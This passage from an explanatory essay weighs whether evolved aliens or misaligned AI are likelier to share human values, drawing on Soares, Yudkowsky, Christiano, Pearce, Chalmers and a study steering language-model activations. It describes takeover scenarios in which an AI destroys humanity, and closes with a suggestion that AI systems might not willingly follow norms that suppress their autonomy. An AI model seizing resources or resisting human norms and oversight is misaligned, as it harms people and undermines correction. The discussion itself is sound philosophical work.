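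Soares expects the target of AI training to break up into separate goals, as evolution's did, but into different ones. Evolution tends to build things that last and multiply, while developers train an AI on tasks they chose in the hope that doing well at them requires intelligence. They mostly use gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a neural network a little at a time to improve its score. Soares thinks the goals an AI ends up with are less likely to include anything we care about. He fears the result would be a simple, uniform universe full of tiny molecular shapes that mean nothing to anyone.

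He doesn't expect aliens to think just like humans, though. He says the list of everything that 90% of spacefaring species have in common might be short. He also suggests that shared values could make aliens more dangerous. A paperclip maximiser would have no interest in pain, but a species that understood and cared about pain might enjoy causing it, as some humans do. He guesses that the overlap in values does more good than harm.

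He is especially unsure how often aliens would be kind to outsiders. He thinks human sympathy spread so widely because our ancestors depended not only on relatives and were too stupid to calculate what each favour would gain them. They also changed too fast for natural selection to narrow their sympathies again. Other species may not have had the same luck. He tentatively guesses that many aliens would trade with us grudgingly and would kill us if we were weaker, while a smaller fraction would be friendly. He imagines ant-people who keep a treaty with us only because we can defend ourselves, and who long to lay eggs in our corpses. Such ants could be reliable trading partners without any impartial concern.

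If evolution produces better values than training does, developers might try to make training more like evolution by putting many AIs in a large pen together and rewarding the ones that proliferate. Soares expects that this would still produce AIs that kill us. He argues that most versions of the pen would lack whatever features of evolution matter, and that many real aliens would kill us too if they could. He thinks the pen would make almost no progress even toward the lesser goal of a future as good as the average alien's, because AI is built so differently from animals and because the designers would get the pen wrong in various ways.

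This is sensible advice for anyone thinking of building such a pen, but it creates a problem for the rest of the argument. If getting a few details of evolution wrong spoils the result, the same should apply to aliens, because evolution on their planets will have differed from ours in many details. Soares needs the differences between planets to matter much less than the differences between a planet and a pen. That may well be true, since creatures on any planet have bodies to feed and young to raise, but he gives no independent way to check.

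### Whether kindness was an accident

Yudkowsky and Soares return to the subject in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin by noting that you may wince when you watch someone drop a rock on their toe. They guess that this reaction arose because our ape ancestors needed to predict one another to tell friends from traitors. Brains are hard to predict, but each ape could use its own similar brain as a template, pretending to be the other ape to see what it would think or feel. The pretended feelings weren't kept fully separate from the ape's own, so seeing another in pain came to hurt a little.

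Gradient descent can't take this shortcut in the same way, because an AI doesn't start with a human-like brain. It can't understand a stubbed toe by imagining stubbing its own, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the difference to that between a human arm and a robot arm. A robot arm works well with metal and electricity. Soft skin and a blood supply are features that were easy for evolution to build, but someone who had studied only human arms might think that any arm needs them.

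The analogy shows that a machine can do a job that empathy does in humans, such as predicting what people will do, without having empathy. It doesn't show that a machine that learns to predict people will lack empathy, since some robot arms do have soft coverings. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their story about the apes is oversimplified, and they think the real one may have begun long before primates.

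They think that even an evolved species could easily have failed to develop kindness. In humans, friendship, romance and family love blurred into a general goodwill, which they attribute to shortcuts in evolution from a time when our ancestors couldn't yet reason such things out. Aliens who became good at arithmetic before they began living in large groups might have instincts that distinguish an individual who shares 50% of their inheritance from one who shares 12.5%. Such aliens could form alliances with relatives, or on terms that everyone explicitly understood, and never develop a general goodwill.

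Accidents of culture also shaped human values. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all humans and gave them equal standing, played a part in ending most slavery. They would like to believe that people would have reached the same conclusion without it, but they don't think history happened that way. Their reading is open to doubt, since Christianity had coexisted with slavery for many centuries. Still, it is hard to be sure that another species, with other religions or none, would have come to care about strangers.

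In a footnote they say they would be "only saddened, not shocked" if just 1 percent of the aliens we met cared about beings like us. They use the figure to illustrate how rare they think such concern might be. They didn't derive it from a model, and they don't predict it. They think this concern is much more likely to be found in an alien society than to appear spontaneously in an AI that developed by solving artificial problems and predicting human text.

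If we take the remark seriously, though, it limits how much evolution can help. If only 1 percent of alien species had impartial concern, AI could be at most one percentage point less likely to have it. Aliens could still be much more likely than AI to share our basic drives, and perhaps our social motives. But an alien's fear of injury wouldn't stop it from harming us. Each accident that Yudkowsky and Soares find in the history of human kindness also gives them less reason to expect kindness from other evolved species.

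Some people suspect that preferring aliens to machines is just prejudice against machines. According to *The New York Times*, the Google co-founder Larry Page once called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this kind of charge in another part of the supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* They say they care about minds of every kind, including ones that run on transistors and want nothing that humans want. They object that most possible minds don't care about other minds in return. A superintelligence that didn't care would probably use up the resources that all the others needed.

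An appeal to "most possible minds" proves little, but Soares presents a better argument as a parable. Some engineers reassure themselves that their AI will at least have complex goals. The AI then burns every human and alien child for fuel and fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows, all different, that nobody watches. An AI with many complicated goals is no better for us than one whose goal is to make paperclips, unless we share some of those goals.

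### Christiano's case for some evolved successors

Christiano took a more hopeful view in 2018. He used "unaligned AI" to mean AI that isn't trying to do what its makers want, and asked whether we should ever be happy for it to inherit the universe. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI.

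Christiano didn't think that just any AI would be a good successor to humanity. People who welcome our AI descendants tend to picture them as children who will spread among the stars and make strange new art, but he thought it equally realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading among the stars and maximising profit in its own strange way. He also disagreed with colleagues who thought that no unaligned AI could be a good successor. He thought an AI was particularly likely to be a good successor if it came from exactly the same distribution over possible civilisations as we did.

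To make this concrete, he described a way of building AI that he admitted was hopelessly impractical:

1. Simulate the Earth on a computer.
2. Keep waiting, and restarting if necessary, until evolution produces intelligent creatures with a civilisation.
3. When they are slightly less advanced than we are, show them the real world and hand it over.

If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, which Christiano thought better than each facing a 10% risk of extinction. But a selfish civilisation would keep its own world and might be given another. He therefore proposed first testing whether the simulated creatures would take the same risk for creatures they had simulated, and giving control only to those that passed. If one civilisation in ten passed, the search would take about ten times as many resources.

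Christiano also considered a simulation that differed a little from our own history. The planets might be 10% smaller, a smaller population might evolve over more generations, or the programmers might pick some of the random events so that life started sooner. He had a weak intuition that none of these changes would make a big moral difference.

This may be compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that kindness depended on a string of accidents, because the two views may be about different details. The size of a planet, for example, probably has little to do with whether its inhabitants learn arithmetic before they form large groups. Christiano's small changes could be harmless while the ones that worry Yudkowsky and Soares are disastrous. Nobody can rerun evolution to find out which changes matter, so Christiano's intuition is only a reasonable guess.

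Humans are very weak evidence for his view. Some of us care about strangers, but ours is the only technological civilisation we know of, so this tells us very little about how common such concern is. Any civilisation that knew only itself would find its own values in 100% of known cases. Soares's ant-people could use the same reasoning to conclude that a desire to lay eggs in corpses is probably widespread.

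Christiano's argument rests only partly on shared values. He also finds the golden rule compelling and thinks it might apply to aliens, who are in much the same position as we are. You might give a stranger the last place in a lifeboat because you would want him to do the same for you, even if you knew nothing about his tastes. So part of the disagreement between Christiano and Soares is about what we owe other civilisations, and better evidence about what aliens want would not settle that part.

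Christiano said that, if he had to guess, unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms could recover 25% of the value we would lose by failing to align it. Further thought, he said, might move the figure to 0% or above 90%. His guess is about how good he thinks the future would be, not how many AIs or aliens share our values. He still preferred to build aligned AI, because people could then take their time over such decisions.

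His imaginary successors would run on computers, but natural selection would have produced their basic design, so they count as evolved minds here. The thought experiment therefore counts against the idea that being artificial makes a mind alien, not against the claim that evolved minds resemble us. It also gives no reason to favour AI produced by gradient descent.

### From "need not" to "will not"

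Bostrom wrote that an AI need not care about any of the things that evolved creatures care about. People often remember this as a claim that an AI will not care about them. They make the same mistake with the orthogonality thesis, treating what is possible as likely.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to this slide, arguing that people often assume AI will have alien or even random preferences unless somebody makes an extraordinary effort to align it. The post attributes this assumption largely to the stereotype of the paperclip maximiser, based partly on a Twitter poll. Such a poll is weak evidence about why people believe something, and a belief that comes from a stereotype can still be true. But the objection is right, and anyone who predicts alien preferences needs a further reason.

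Bostrom argued in 2012 that simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like ones. This was reasonable if programmers were going to write an AI's goals directly into its code, since they can easily write a program that counts but don't know how to write one that is kind. But the developers of language models train a network and then try to find out what it does, rather than writing goals into its code, so how easy a goal is to program doesn't show how easy it is to produce by training.

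Soares's account of shattered targets better supports the step from "need not" to "will not", because it at least refers to how training works. It is hard to see why an AI rewarded for solving puzzles would come to love its children. But the account leaves open which pieces a given target will shatter into. Few observers would have predicted that selection for leaving descendants would produce people who use contraception and adopt stray cats.

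### Whether AI's origin is separate from ours

The argument also assumes that AI's origin is unrelated to ours, or at least passes on none of our values. A software copy of a human brain, the exception Bostrom allowed for, might keep some human motives even after engineers made it superintelligent. Few people would say that such a copy must be more foreign to us than a giant insect.

Language models learn from human writing and human approval, so they fall between a copied brain and a program that starts with nothing human in it. An alien's mind came from the same kind of process as ours but has a completely separate history, while a language model's mind came from a different kind of process that drew on the products of our history. If we count only the first kind of relation, we assume from the start that the alien resembles us more.

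Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate part of this reply in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that we can't expect an AI to become a good citizen just because we raised it like a child. Our culture affects us as it does because of how human brains respond to it. A cat raised in a Christian household doesn't become a Christian, and a different species in our place would have responded differently to the same events.

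They are right that exposure to human culture isn't enough. But a language model differs somewhat from the cat, because training changes it until it can continue human writing much as a person would. To do that, it has to learn how people respond to an insult or a death in the family, whether or not it comes to share their feelings. An alien would not have learned any of this. Whether aliens will resemble us more than AI does therefore depends on how far a model adopts the human values it learns about, and we can't infer that from the fact that it didn't evolve.

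## The view that consciousness brings values with it

Someone who snatches a hand off a hot stove does it because the stove hurts, not to leave more descendants. Natural selection may explain why people feel pain, but a person in pain seems to need no further reason to want it to stop. If the same is true of anything that can feel pain, then every such mind has this in common with us, whether it evolved or was built.

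Psychologists call the pleasant or unpleasant quality of an experience its valence. The taste of honey usually has positive valence, and toothache has negative valence. The view that consciousness brings values with it combines three claims:

- Every conscious being has experiences with valence.
- Every being that has such experiences prefers the pleasant ones to the unpleasant ones.
- Beings that share this preference share values.

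Each claim needs its own argument. Even if toothache is unpleasant for everyone who has it, some conscious minds may be unable to feel anything like it, and those that can may not care when others feel it.

### Pearce's argument from agony

The British philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all animals, holds a bold version of the view. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he calls the pleasure-pain axis "the world's inbuilt metric of value and disvalue". He argues that nobody in agony wonders whether it is bad for them, because its badness is part of what it feels like, while people can at least ask whether almost anything else is bad, even slavery.

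Pearce argues that the badness is an objective fact even though it exists only in minds, and compares it to the experience of seeing red. Minds are part of the physical world, so it is a fact about the world that someone is seeing red, and equally a fact that someone is having an experience that is bad for them. Brian Tomasik, a writer on suffering who took part in the same conversation, replied that the value still depends on a mind's judgment. His reply matters more for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, than for whether minds share values, since Pearce needs only that every mind in agony makes the same judgment.

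Pearce argues that all minds that feel pleasure and pain would find pleasure good and pain bad. We can easily imagine people who see red where we see green, or who hate ice cream, but he says we can't imagine a civilisation whose members find despair good and bliss bad. Masochists are no exception, in his view, because they enjoy the natural opioids that their bodies release. A warrior culture might admire people who endure great pain, but only because the pain is unpleasant.

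The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette defends a related position. Her *Precis of the Feeling of Value* defines something as bad in itself if it is never worth pursuing for its own sake and is worth avoiding, all else being equal. The phrase "all else being equal" matters because people who dislike pain still go to the dentist. Pearce's claim is best understood in the same way, as the claim that pain always counts against whatever causes it, even when other considerations outweigh it.

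Pearce's argument suggests that unpleasantness and preference are very closely linked, but it doesn't explain why a conscious mind would have pleasant or unpleasant experiences at all. Some neuroscientists have tried to explain that.

### Feeling and the regulation of the body

A human body has to keep its temperature, blood sugar, salt and oxygen within narrow limits, or it dies. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, in books including *The Feeling of What Happens* (1999), argues that feelings grew out of this regulation. Hunger, thirst and nausea are ways of feeling the state of the body. Roughly, feelings are pleasant when the body is in a good state and unpleasant when it is in trouble.

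Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, goes further in *The Hidden Spring* (2021) and treats feeling as the foundation of all consciousness. He locates its source in the upper brainstem, an old part of the brain, and thinks the cortex adds perception and thought. He points to children born with almost no cortex who seem delighted or upset by what happens to them. Solms thinks that when an animal has many needs and no reflex for its situation, it uses feelings to work out which need comes first and whether its attempts to meet that need are working. For example, we breathe without noticing until we can't get air, and then the feeling of suffocation drives out every other concern.

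Anil Seth, another neuroscientist, argues in *Being You* (2021) that the brain constantly predicts the body's state in order to control it. In his view, emotions and moods are what those predictions feel like. He thinks our experience of the outside world rests on the same process, and he doubts that making computers more intelligent will make them conscious.

If accounts like these are right, consciousness began with a body's needs, and any conscious being will find some things good and others bad.

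Heylighen thinks that no mind could pick out what is relevant without values, but he traces value back to before minds existed. A living cell constantly rebuilds its own parts, a process biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production, and it dies if it stops. Some things therefore help the cell and others harm it, even though it has no opinions. Its membrane lets nutrients in and keeps toxins out. A swimming bacterium changes direction when food becomes scarcer or poison more concentrated. Animals have far more elaborate ways of telling good conditions from bad, and Heylighen thinks that to feel something is to experience a situation as affecting one's own life for better or worse.

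Heylighen concludes that language models have neither feelings nor values of their own. A model produces text for people, but it doesn't produce its own parts. If the power fails, the model stops and does nothing to restore it, because that is the job of the data centre's staff. Nothing in a prompt can threaten or benefit the model. It has "acquired preferences", which it learned from people, but no "inherent values". According to Heylighen, a robot body wouldn't change this, because a robot is mostly hard, inert material that needs only electricity. He thinks nobody is close to building anything that can feel, though he doesn't claim that only biological organisms ever could.

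Heylighen is more convincing about where values came from than about where they can occur. Writing began largely as a way to keep accounts of grain and livestock, but people also use it for love letters. Similarly, if feelings began as a way to keep bodies alive, a different system might still have them for another reason. A patient on a ventilator and a drip can still be in pain, even though she depends on hospital staff much as a model depends on data centre staff. Heylighen could point out that her cells are still rebuilding themselves, but it isn't obvious why her embarrassment at forgetting a nurse's name should depend on that.

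But if only self-maintaining systems can be conscious, the conscious minds would be nearly the same as the evolved ones, because as far as we know, natural selection produced every complex self-maintaining system on Earth. The exceptions would be organisms too simple to feel anything and any artificial organisms that people might one day build. (Solms thinks a machine with feelings is possible.) The view is therefore hard to test, since every creature we know to be conscious also evolved.

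The view offers little comfort to people who hope that AI will become conscious and come to care about things as we do. On Heylighen's account, today's machines won't become conscious, and Pearce agrees for a different reason. In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), a collection of his posts, Pearce claims that ordinary digital computers can't combine information into a unified experience. He calls them zombies, the philosophers' term for beings that behave as if they were conscious but feel nothing. If he is right, we can learn a lot about octopuses from the pleasure-pain axis, but we can't use it to predict what a language model will do.

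### Whether every conscious mind feels pleasure or pain

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, describes imaginary conscious beings that see, hear, think and act but never feel anything good or bad, such as pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. He calls them philosophical Vulcans, after the *Star Trek* species that keeps its emotions under control. A philosophical Vulcan wouldn't eat a good meal for enjoyment, but it might still devote its life to science, or to helping its neighbours, because it judged these things important.

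If Vulcans, conscious beings with no good or bad feelings, are possible, then consciousness doesn't guarantee valence. Chalmers argues that many everyday experiences already seem neutral, and that there must be a neutral point between positive and negative feelings. This is good evidence that neutral moments exist, but weaker evidence that a mind could have only neutral moments, because the ones we know about all happen to creatures that can also suffer. Solms would say that even looking at a wall, which seems neutral, depends on a background of feeling that we have stopped noticing.

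Chalmers knows of no human Vulcans, but some people partly resemble them. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, doesn't feel physical pain and seems to experience little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of pleasant experiences. People with anhedonia, which often accompanies severe depression, feel little or no pleasure. Cases like these suggest that a mind can lack most pleasant or most unpleasant feelings and still be conscious. Nobody has found a person who lacks both, and such a person would be hard to recognise if they behaved normally.

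In pain asymbolia, a rare condition that can follow damage to certain parts of the brain, often including the insula, patients say that they feel pain and can describe where it is and how strong it is, but that it doesn't bother them. Some smile when a doctor pricks them and don't pull their hand away. One interpretation is that they have kept the sensation of pain but lost its unpleasantness. If so, the sensation can occur without the unpleasantness, even though pain looks like the clearest case of an experience with valence built in. Philosophers dispute this reading, and some think the patients have instead lost concern for their own bodies. These patients still enjoy and dislike other things, so they aren't examples of conscious beings without valence.

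To show how a machine might have some aspects of consciousness without others, Shanahan imagines an AI that understands its surroundings well enough for us to want to call it conscious of them, but that has no emotions and can't suffer. Chalmers considers this a serious possibility. Engineers have standard ways of building systems with at least something like perception and thought, and researchers have proposed what else such systems might need to be conscious, such as a model of themselves. Nobody has a comparable method for producing pleasure and pain. Some people equate them with the rewards used in training, but Chalmers finds little agreement about this. He thinks we might therefore build conscious machines before we build any that can feel pleasure or pain.

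Animals probably developed in the opposite order. Chalmers thinks feelings are among the most primitive kinds of consciousness in evolution, so all or most conscious animals have them. Even insects, if they are conscious, very plausibly feel pain. The claim that every conscious being has experiences with valence is therefore probably true, or nearly true, of animals, but much less certain for anything that people build. We hardly need the claim for animals, though, because evolution already explains why they want to avoid injury.

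Shanahan raises a further difficulty, drawn from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. We feel that there must be a fact about whether a machine is conscious, though we don't feel that way about whether a painting is beautiful. Shanahan thinks this feeling about consciousness may come from the way we use words. If he is right, it could be unclear which machines a rule about "all conscious minds" applies to.

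### Whether minds always prefer what feels good

Pearce said he would struggle to conceive of an intelligence that valued its own agony. Tomasik replied that this depends on what "suffering" means. If wanting to avoid an experience is part of what makes it suffering, then by definition nobody seeks suffering for its own sake. If the unpleasant feeling is separate from the urge to avoid it, a mind could have the feeling without the urge. People already override discomfort when they go out in the cold to fetch something. Tomasik imagined a mind whose motivational system went further and drove it to cause its own feelings of pain. He added that we don't see this in nature because it would be so bad for survival.

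Pearce agreed that creatures that pursue their own pain are absent because they would die out. This is a significant concession. If that is right, natural selection is what keeps preferences consistent with feelings, and a mind that didn't evolve might have nothing to keep them consistent.

Experiments on rats support Tomasik. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure that a reward gives, from "wanting", the motivation to get it. In work that began in the late 1980s, he and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' brains. Afterwards, the rats seemed to like sugar without wanting it. They stopped eating and would have starved with food beside them, but when the researchers put sugar water into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as much as before, an expression that human babies also make at sweet tastes.

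In a 2020 experiment, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge produced nearly the reverse. They gave rats access to a rod that shocked them when they touched it. A normal rat touches such a rod once or twice and then keeps away. For some rats, the researchers used a laser to activate cells in the central amygdala, a small region deep in the brain, whenever the rats interacted with the rod. Many of these rats kept going back to touch the rod despite the shocks.

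Rats can't report what they feel, and the laser might have dulled the pain or made it oddly enjoyable. The researchers interpreted the attraction as wanting without liking. If they are right, the rats are a limited example of the creature that Pearce couldn't conceive of. The experiment doesn't refute the more careful claim that a being that feels pain has some reason to avoid it, but that claim is about what the being ought to do and doesn't predict its behavior.

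Some human cases are puzzling too. Pearce mentions Buddhist monks who have burned themselves to death, apparently indifferent to the pain, and admits that he has no adequate explanation.

Preference may also be possible without feeling. Chalmers cites Berridge's distinction as evidence that Vulcans could have real desires. Declan Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, argues against Chalmers that beings with no capacity for feeling don't matter morally for their own sake. As Chalmers reports the dispute, Smithies compares Vulcans to Radioman, an imaginary person with a brute urge to switch on every radio he sees, though not to hear the news or enjoy the music. Smithies thinks Radioman has no good reason to do this and doesn't truly desire it. Chalmers answers that a Vulcan scientist is different because she thinks her research is important. If Chalmers is right, though,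 a Vulcan's values depend on what she judges important, which consciousness alone doesn't determine, so one Vulcan might care about all sentient life while another might think only prime numbers matter.

Language models provide another test of the link between valence and choice, although nobody knows whether they feel anything. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) recorded the internal activity of seven models as they processed short passages about states such as contentment and dread. They then calculated the average difference in activity between the pleasant and unpleasant passages. Next, they had each model "visit" two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and write a few sentences about each visit. During visits to one of the zones, they added this difference to the model's activity or subtracted it. Finally, they stopped altering the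 model's activity and asked which zone it would like to continue in.

Models tended to choose a zone that the researchers had paired with the pleasant pattern and to avoid one paired with the unpleasant pattern. This might only be because the models had written nicer descriptions of the first kind of zone and then read them. So Berg and Kaiser ran a version in which the models wrote all the text without interference. The researchers added the pattern only while the model reprocessed its finished text about one zone, which changed the stored results of its internal calculations but not the text. The models' preferences still shifted, and a stronger pattern shifted them more. The effect was robust in five of the seven models.

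These models therefore have internal states that resemble valence in how they affect choices. Other results suggest that the models weren't acting on how they themselves had felt. The effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit, and when the researchers asked the model to predict the choice of a third person who had never been to either zone. The models seemed to treat pleasantness as a fact about the place, much as a person might recommend a hotel after reading a good review, without having stayed there. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which traced how descriptions of pain and pleasure affect decisions inside a language model, likewise warns that learned associations between words could explain such results without any feeling.

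Berg and Kaiser also studied one model at several stages of its training. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, could already represent the difference between pleasant and unpleasant states, but the hidden pattern had almost no effect on its choices. The effect appeared mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of answers, one of which people or graders preferred. This looks like a distant parallel to how natural selection may have connected valence to choice in animals, and it is a reason to doubt that valence automatically brings a matching preference.

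Heylighen wrote that when a prompt appears to upset a model, the only trace left is the text of the conversation. Despite the finding, this is still true in ordinary use, because anyone with the same model and text can recompute the stored calculations. The stored calculations differed from what the text would produce only because Berg and Kaiser had tampered with them.

### Whether minds that avoid pain share values

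A stoat and a rabbit both feel pain and dislike it, yet when the stoat bites the rabbit's neck and the rabbit screams, the stoat bites harder. If they share a value, it is only in the sense that each wants the same kind of thing for itself, like two tired people who both want the last bed in a hostel. The more alike they are in this respect, the more their wants conflict.

So even if every conscious being felt pleasure and pain, and preferred pleasure, they might have nothing like impartial concern. They might not have social motives either, since a solitary creature can enjoy the sun and hate the cold. They might not even share our basic drives, because pleasure and pain can attach to almost anything. Chillies burn a mouse's mouth but don't bother a parrot, whose nerves barely respond to the chemical that causes the burning. Natural selection tied pain to injury in animals, but a designer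 could tie it to something else. An artificial mind might feel bliss when it sorted gravel and agony when it saw the colour blue, and not mind being damaged. It would still prefer pleasant experiences to unpleasant ones, as we do.

Pearce knows that evolution didn't make us care equally about everyone's suffering, but he thinks we can come to do so by reasoning. He argues that his suffering is bad for him and that science gives him no grounds for thinking he is special. He concludes that suffering is bad for any sentient being.

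The conclusion may mean that whoever suffers finds their suffering bad for them, which follows easily. Or it may mean that everyone has a reason to prevent everyone's suffering, which is what Pearce needs if shared feelings are to produce shared values. A stoat capable of reasoning could accept that a rabbit's pain is just as bad for the rabbit as the stoat's own pain is for the stoat, and still eat the rabbit.

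Pearce would say that such a stoat hadn't fully understood the rabbit's pain. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. Pearce thinks that anyone with complete access to another creature's agony would find it as awful as the creature does, and that indifference is therefore a kind of ignorance. He has made the same argument about the paperclip maximiser, suggesting that it might abandon its goal if it discovered what agony is like.

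Yudkowsky replied that a paperclip maximiser could predict everything that pain makes people do and say, including the books they write about it, without having any machinery for pleasure and pain. If a mind had to be moved by pain to understand it, then Pearce wouldn't understand paperclips, since he has no urge to make them. Yudkowsky's reply seems right about the kind of understanding that makes a mind powerful. Pearce may still be right that a mind that has never felt pain is missing something, but nothing forces the paperclip maximiser to acquire it.

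Another problem is that a mind could feel what others feel and still not want to help them. A stoat that felt every rabbit's pain would have a reason to make the feeling stop, but it could do that by giving up hunting, learning to kill faster, or finding a way to block the feeling. People who are upset by a beggar's misery sometimes give him money and sometimes cross the road. They share his bad feeling, but whether they want to end his or only their own depends on something else about them. Pearce's best reply is that reason supplies the desire to end the suffering of others, but that is a claim about reasoning rather than about feeling.

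### Intelligence without consciousness

All three claims are about conscious minds, so they don't cover a mind that plans and builds but has no experiences. Shanahan tends to think that even very high intelligence doesn't require consciousness. Soares, who ranks a future run by aliens above one run by misaligned AI, thinks that intelligent minds without consciousness may be very common.

He illustrates the idea with an imaginary time machine. It performs a random series of actions, checks whether the universe is full of paperclips, and if not, resets time and tries again until it finds a series that works. To an observer in the history that survives, the machine would look like a brilliant strategist that foresaw every attack on its factories, although it never had a thought. Nobody could build it, and a device with unlimited attempts isn't much like a mind that has to get things right the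 first time. So the example shows that steering the world towards a goal doesn't in itself require experience, but leaves open whether doing so efficiently does.

Soares also thinks we are too quick to infer feelings from behaviour. Suppose that people always silently said "I sneezed" to themselves after sneezing, and that this silent remark was what mattered morally. A dog's sneeze wouldn't show that the dog had made the remark too, because whatever causes the sneeze needn't cause the remark. Similarly, an alien might flinch from a flame for the same evolutionary reasons as we do, but lack whatever further process makes flinching hurt. Soares suspects that human consciousness depends on at least one clumsy shortcut in how our brains represent themselves, and that other species may have evolved without that shortcut.

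He thinks there is a 25% to 33% chance that many advanced alien species, rather than few, are sentient. This assumes that his picture of consciousness contains no huge mistakes. He thinks there is about a one in four chance that it contains one, so the overall probability could be anywhere from 19% to 50%, depending on what one expects in that case. He is more confident about AI. If people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent systems, he thinks there is something like a 90% chance that fewer than 1% would be conscious. He expects consciousness to be rarer in AI than in aliens because he thinks the accidents that made us conscious are less likely to happen in training than in evolution.

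Soares's view is compatible with the expert forecast in *Futures with Digital Minds*, which covered only whether conscious computers are possible in principle. His view is harder to reconcile with those of Damasio and Solms. If feeling is how a creature with many needs decides what to do next, most intelligent aliens should have it, since they will have needs too. Soares only hints at his own theory of consciousness, and says he would have to set it out in full to justify his numbers. Until he does, they are one thoughtful person's beliefs, while Solms's theory has at least some evidence from brain damage.

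Soares's guesses about aliens also separate values from consciousness. The kind of alien he expects to be most common isn't conscious, but has goals and a way of life that we might come to regard as those of distant brothers. Such aliens might trade, argue, tell stories and raise families without experiencing any of it. If a value is something that steers a mind's choices, which is the sense used here, an alien that went hungry to feed its young would have one of the basic drives, and that drive would have come from natural selection without feeling. Some people would still deny that these aliens valued anything.

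## The view that reason leads capable minds to the same values

In Pearce's argument, reason turns a dislike of one's own suffering into concern for everyone's. Immanuel Kant gave reason a larger role. He argued in the eighteenth century that the moral law binds every rational being, human or not, because it comes from reason itself. If he was right, aliens and machines that reasoned carefully would recognise the same basic principles as careful humans, whatever they wanted to begin with.

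The view is most promising for impartial concern, because people sometimes start caring about strangers or farm animals after thinking about it, whereas they fear fire without needing an argument. The view could also imply that capable minds would lose some human values. If the moral truth were strictly impartial, for example, a mind that followed it might have no special loyalty to its friends.

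### The three steps

The argument goes like this:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently capable mind would discover these truths.
3. Discovering them would move it to act on them.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The argument works only if all three claims are true, and philosophers disagree about each of them.

The philosopher J. L. Mackie denied that objective moral truths exist. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, explains that Mackie found objective moral properties too "queer" to exist, because they would be unlike anything else in nature and we would need a special sense to detect them. Richard Boyd and David Brink reply that moral properties are ordinary natural properties, grounded in things like human biology, psychology and social life.

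This reply makes moral truths easier to believe in, but it may make them less relevant to other minds. If kindness is good because of what humans are like, an alien could learn that as a fact about humans, much as we learn how bonobos settle quarrels, without taking it as a reason to be kind. Lu suspects that theories built around human nature won't apply to AI without substantial changes.

The claim that moral discoveries move people to act is a form of internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Michael Smith defends a version that applies only to people who are practically rational. Brink rejects internalism, although he believes in moral truths.

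Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in the nature of morality, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that moral realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. The argument needs both views to be true, and most specialists don't hold both, although the share of philosophers who believe something isn't the probability that it is true.

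### The man who ignores Tuesdays

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known example of a preference that seems irrational no matter what a person wants. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He would make this choice without any confusion, knowing that he is the one who will suffer, that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day, and that he will hate it when Tuesday comes.

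Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and so would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. If people's reasons depend only on what they want, this man is making no mistake, but Parfit thought he was plainly irrational. If Parfit was right, some preferences may be mistaken in themselves, perhaps including an AI's preference for making paperclips.

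The philosopher Sharon Street has defended the man against the charge of irrationality. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, a 2009 blog post, sets out her defence and answers it. In one version, the man starts to care at midnight, when Tuesday begins. His earlier selves have then been plotting against his Tuesday self, so he seems less like one irrational person than two people in conflict. In another version, he remains indifferent throughout Tuesday, as calm as a monk walking on hot coals. He then seems less irrational, but perhaps only because he isn't really suffering.

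The post proposes a test that rules out this calm. Scientists offer the man a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, and will brainwash him on Tuesday into thinking it is Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as before.

This is a good defence of Parfit's intuition, but it does little to show that capable minds will share our values. Parfit's man ignores his own pain, so curing him would make him prudent rather than kind. Bostrom also points out that the man could be superb at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. The example works only because the man already knows everything relevant, so it is hard to see how becoming more intelligent would cure him.

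### The comparison with mathematics

Some realists compare moral truths with mathematical ones. Numbers aren't physical objects, yet people proved by reasoning alone that there is no largest prime number. A superintelligent machine would have to be very good at this kind of reasoning, so it might discover moral truths the same way. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) suggests that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about them. She adds that AI systems wouldn't willingly follow shared norms if people used those norms to suppress their autonomy.

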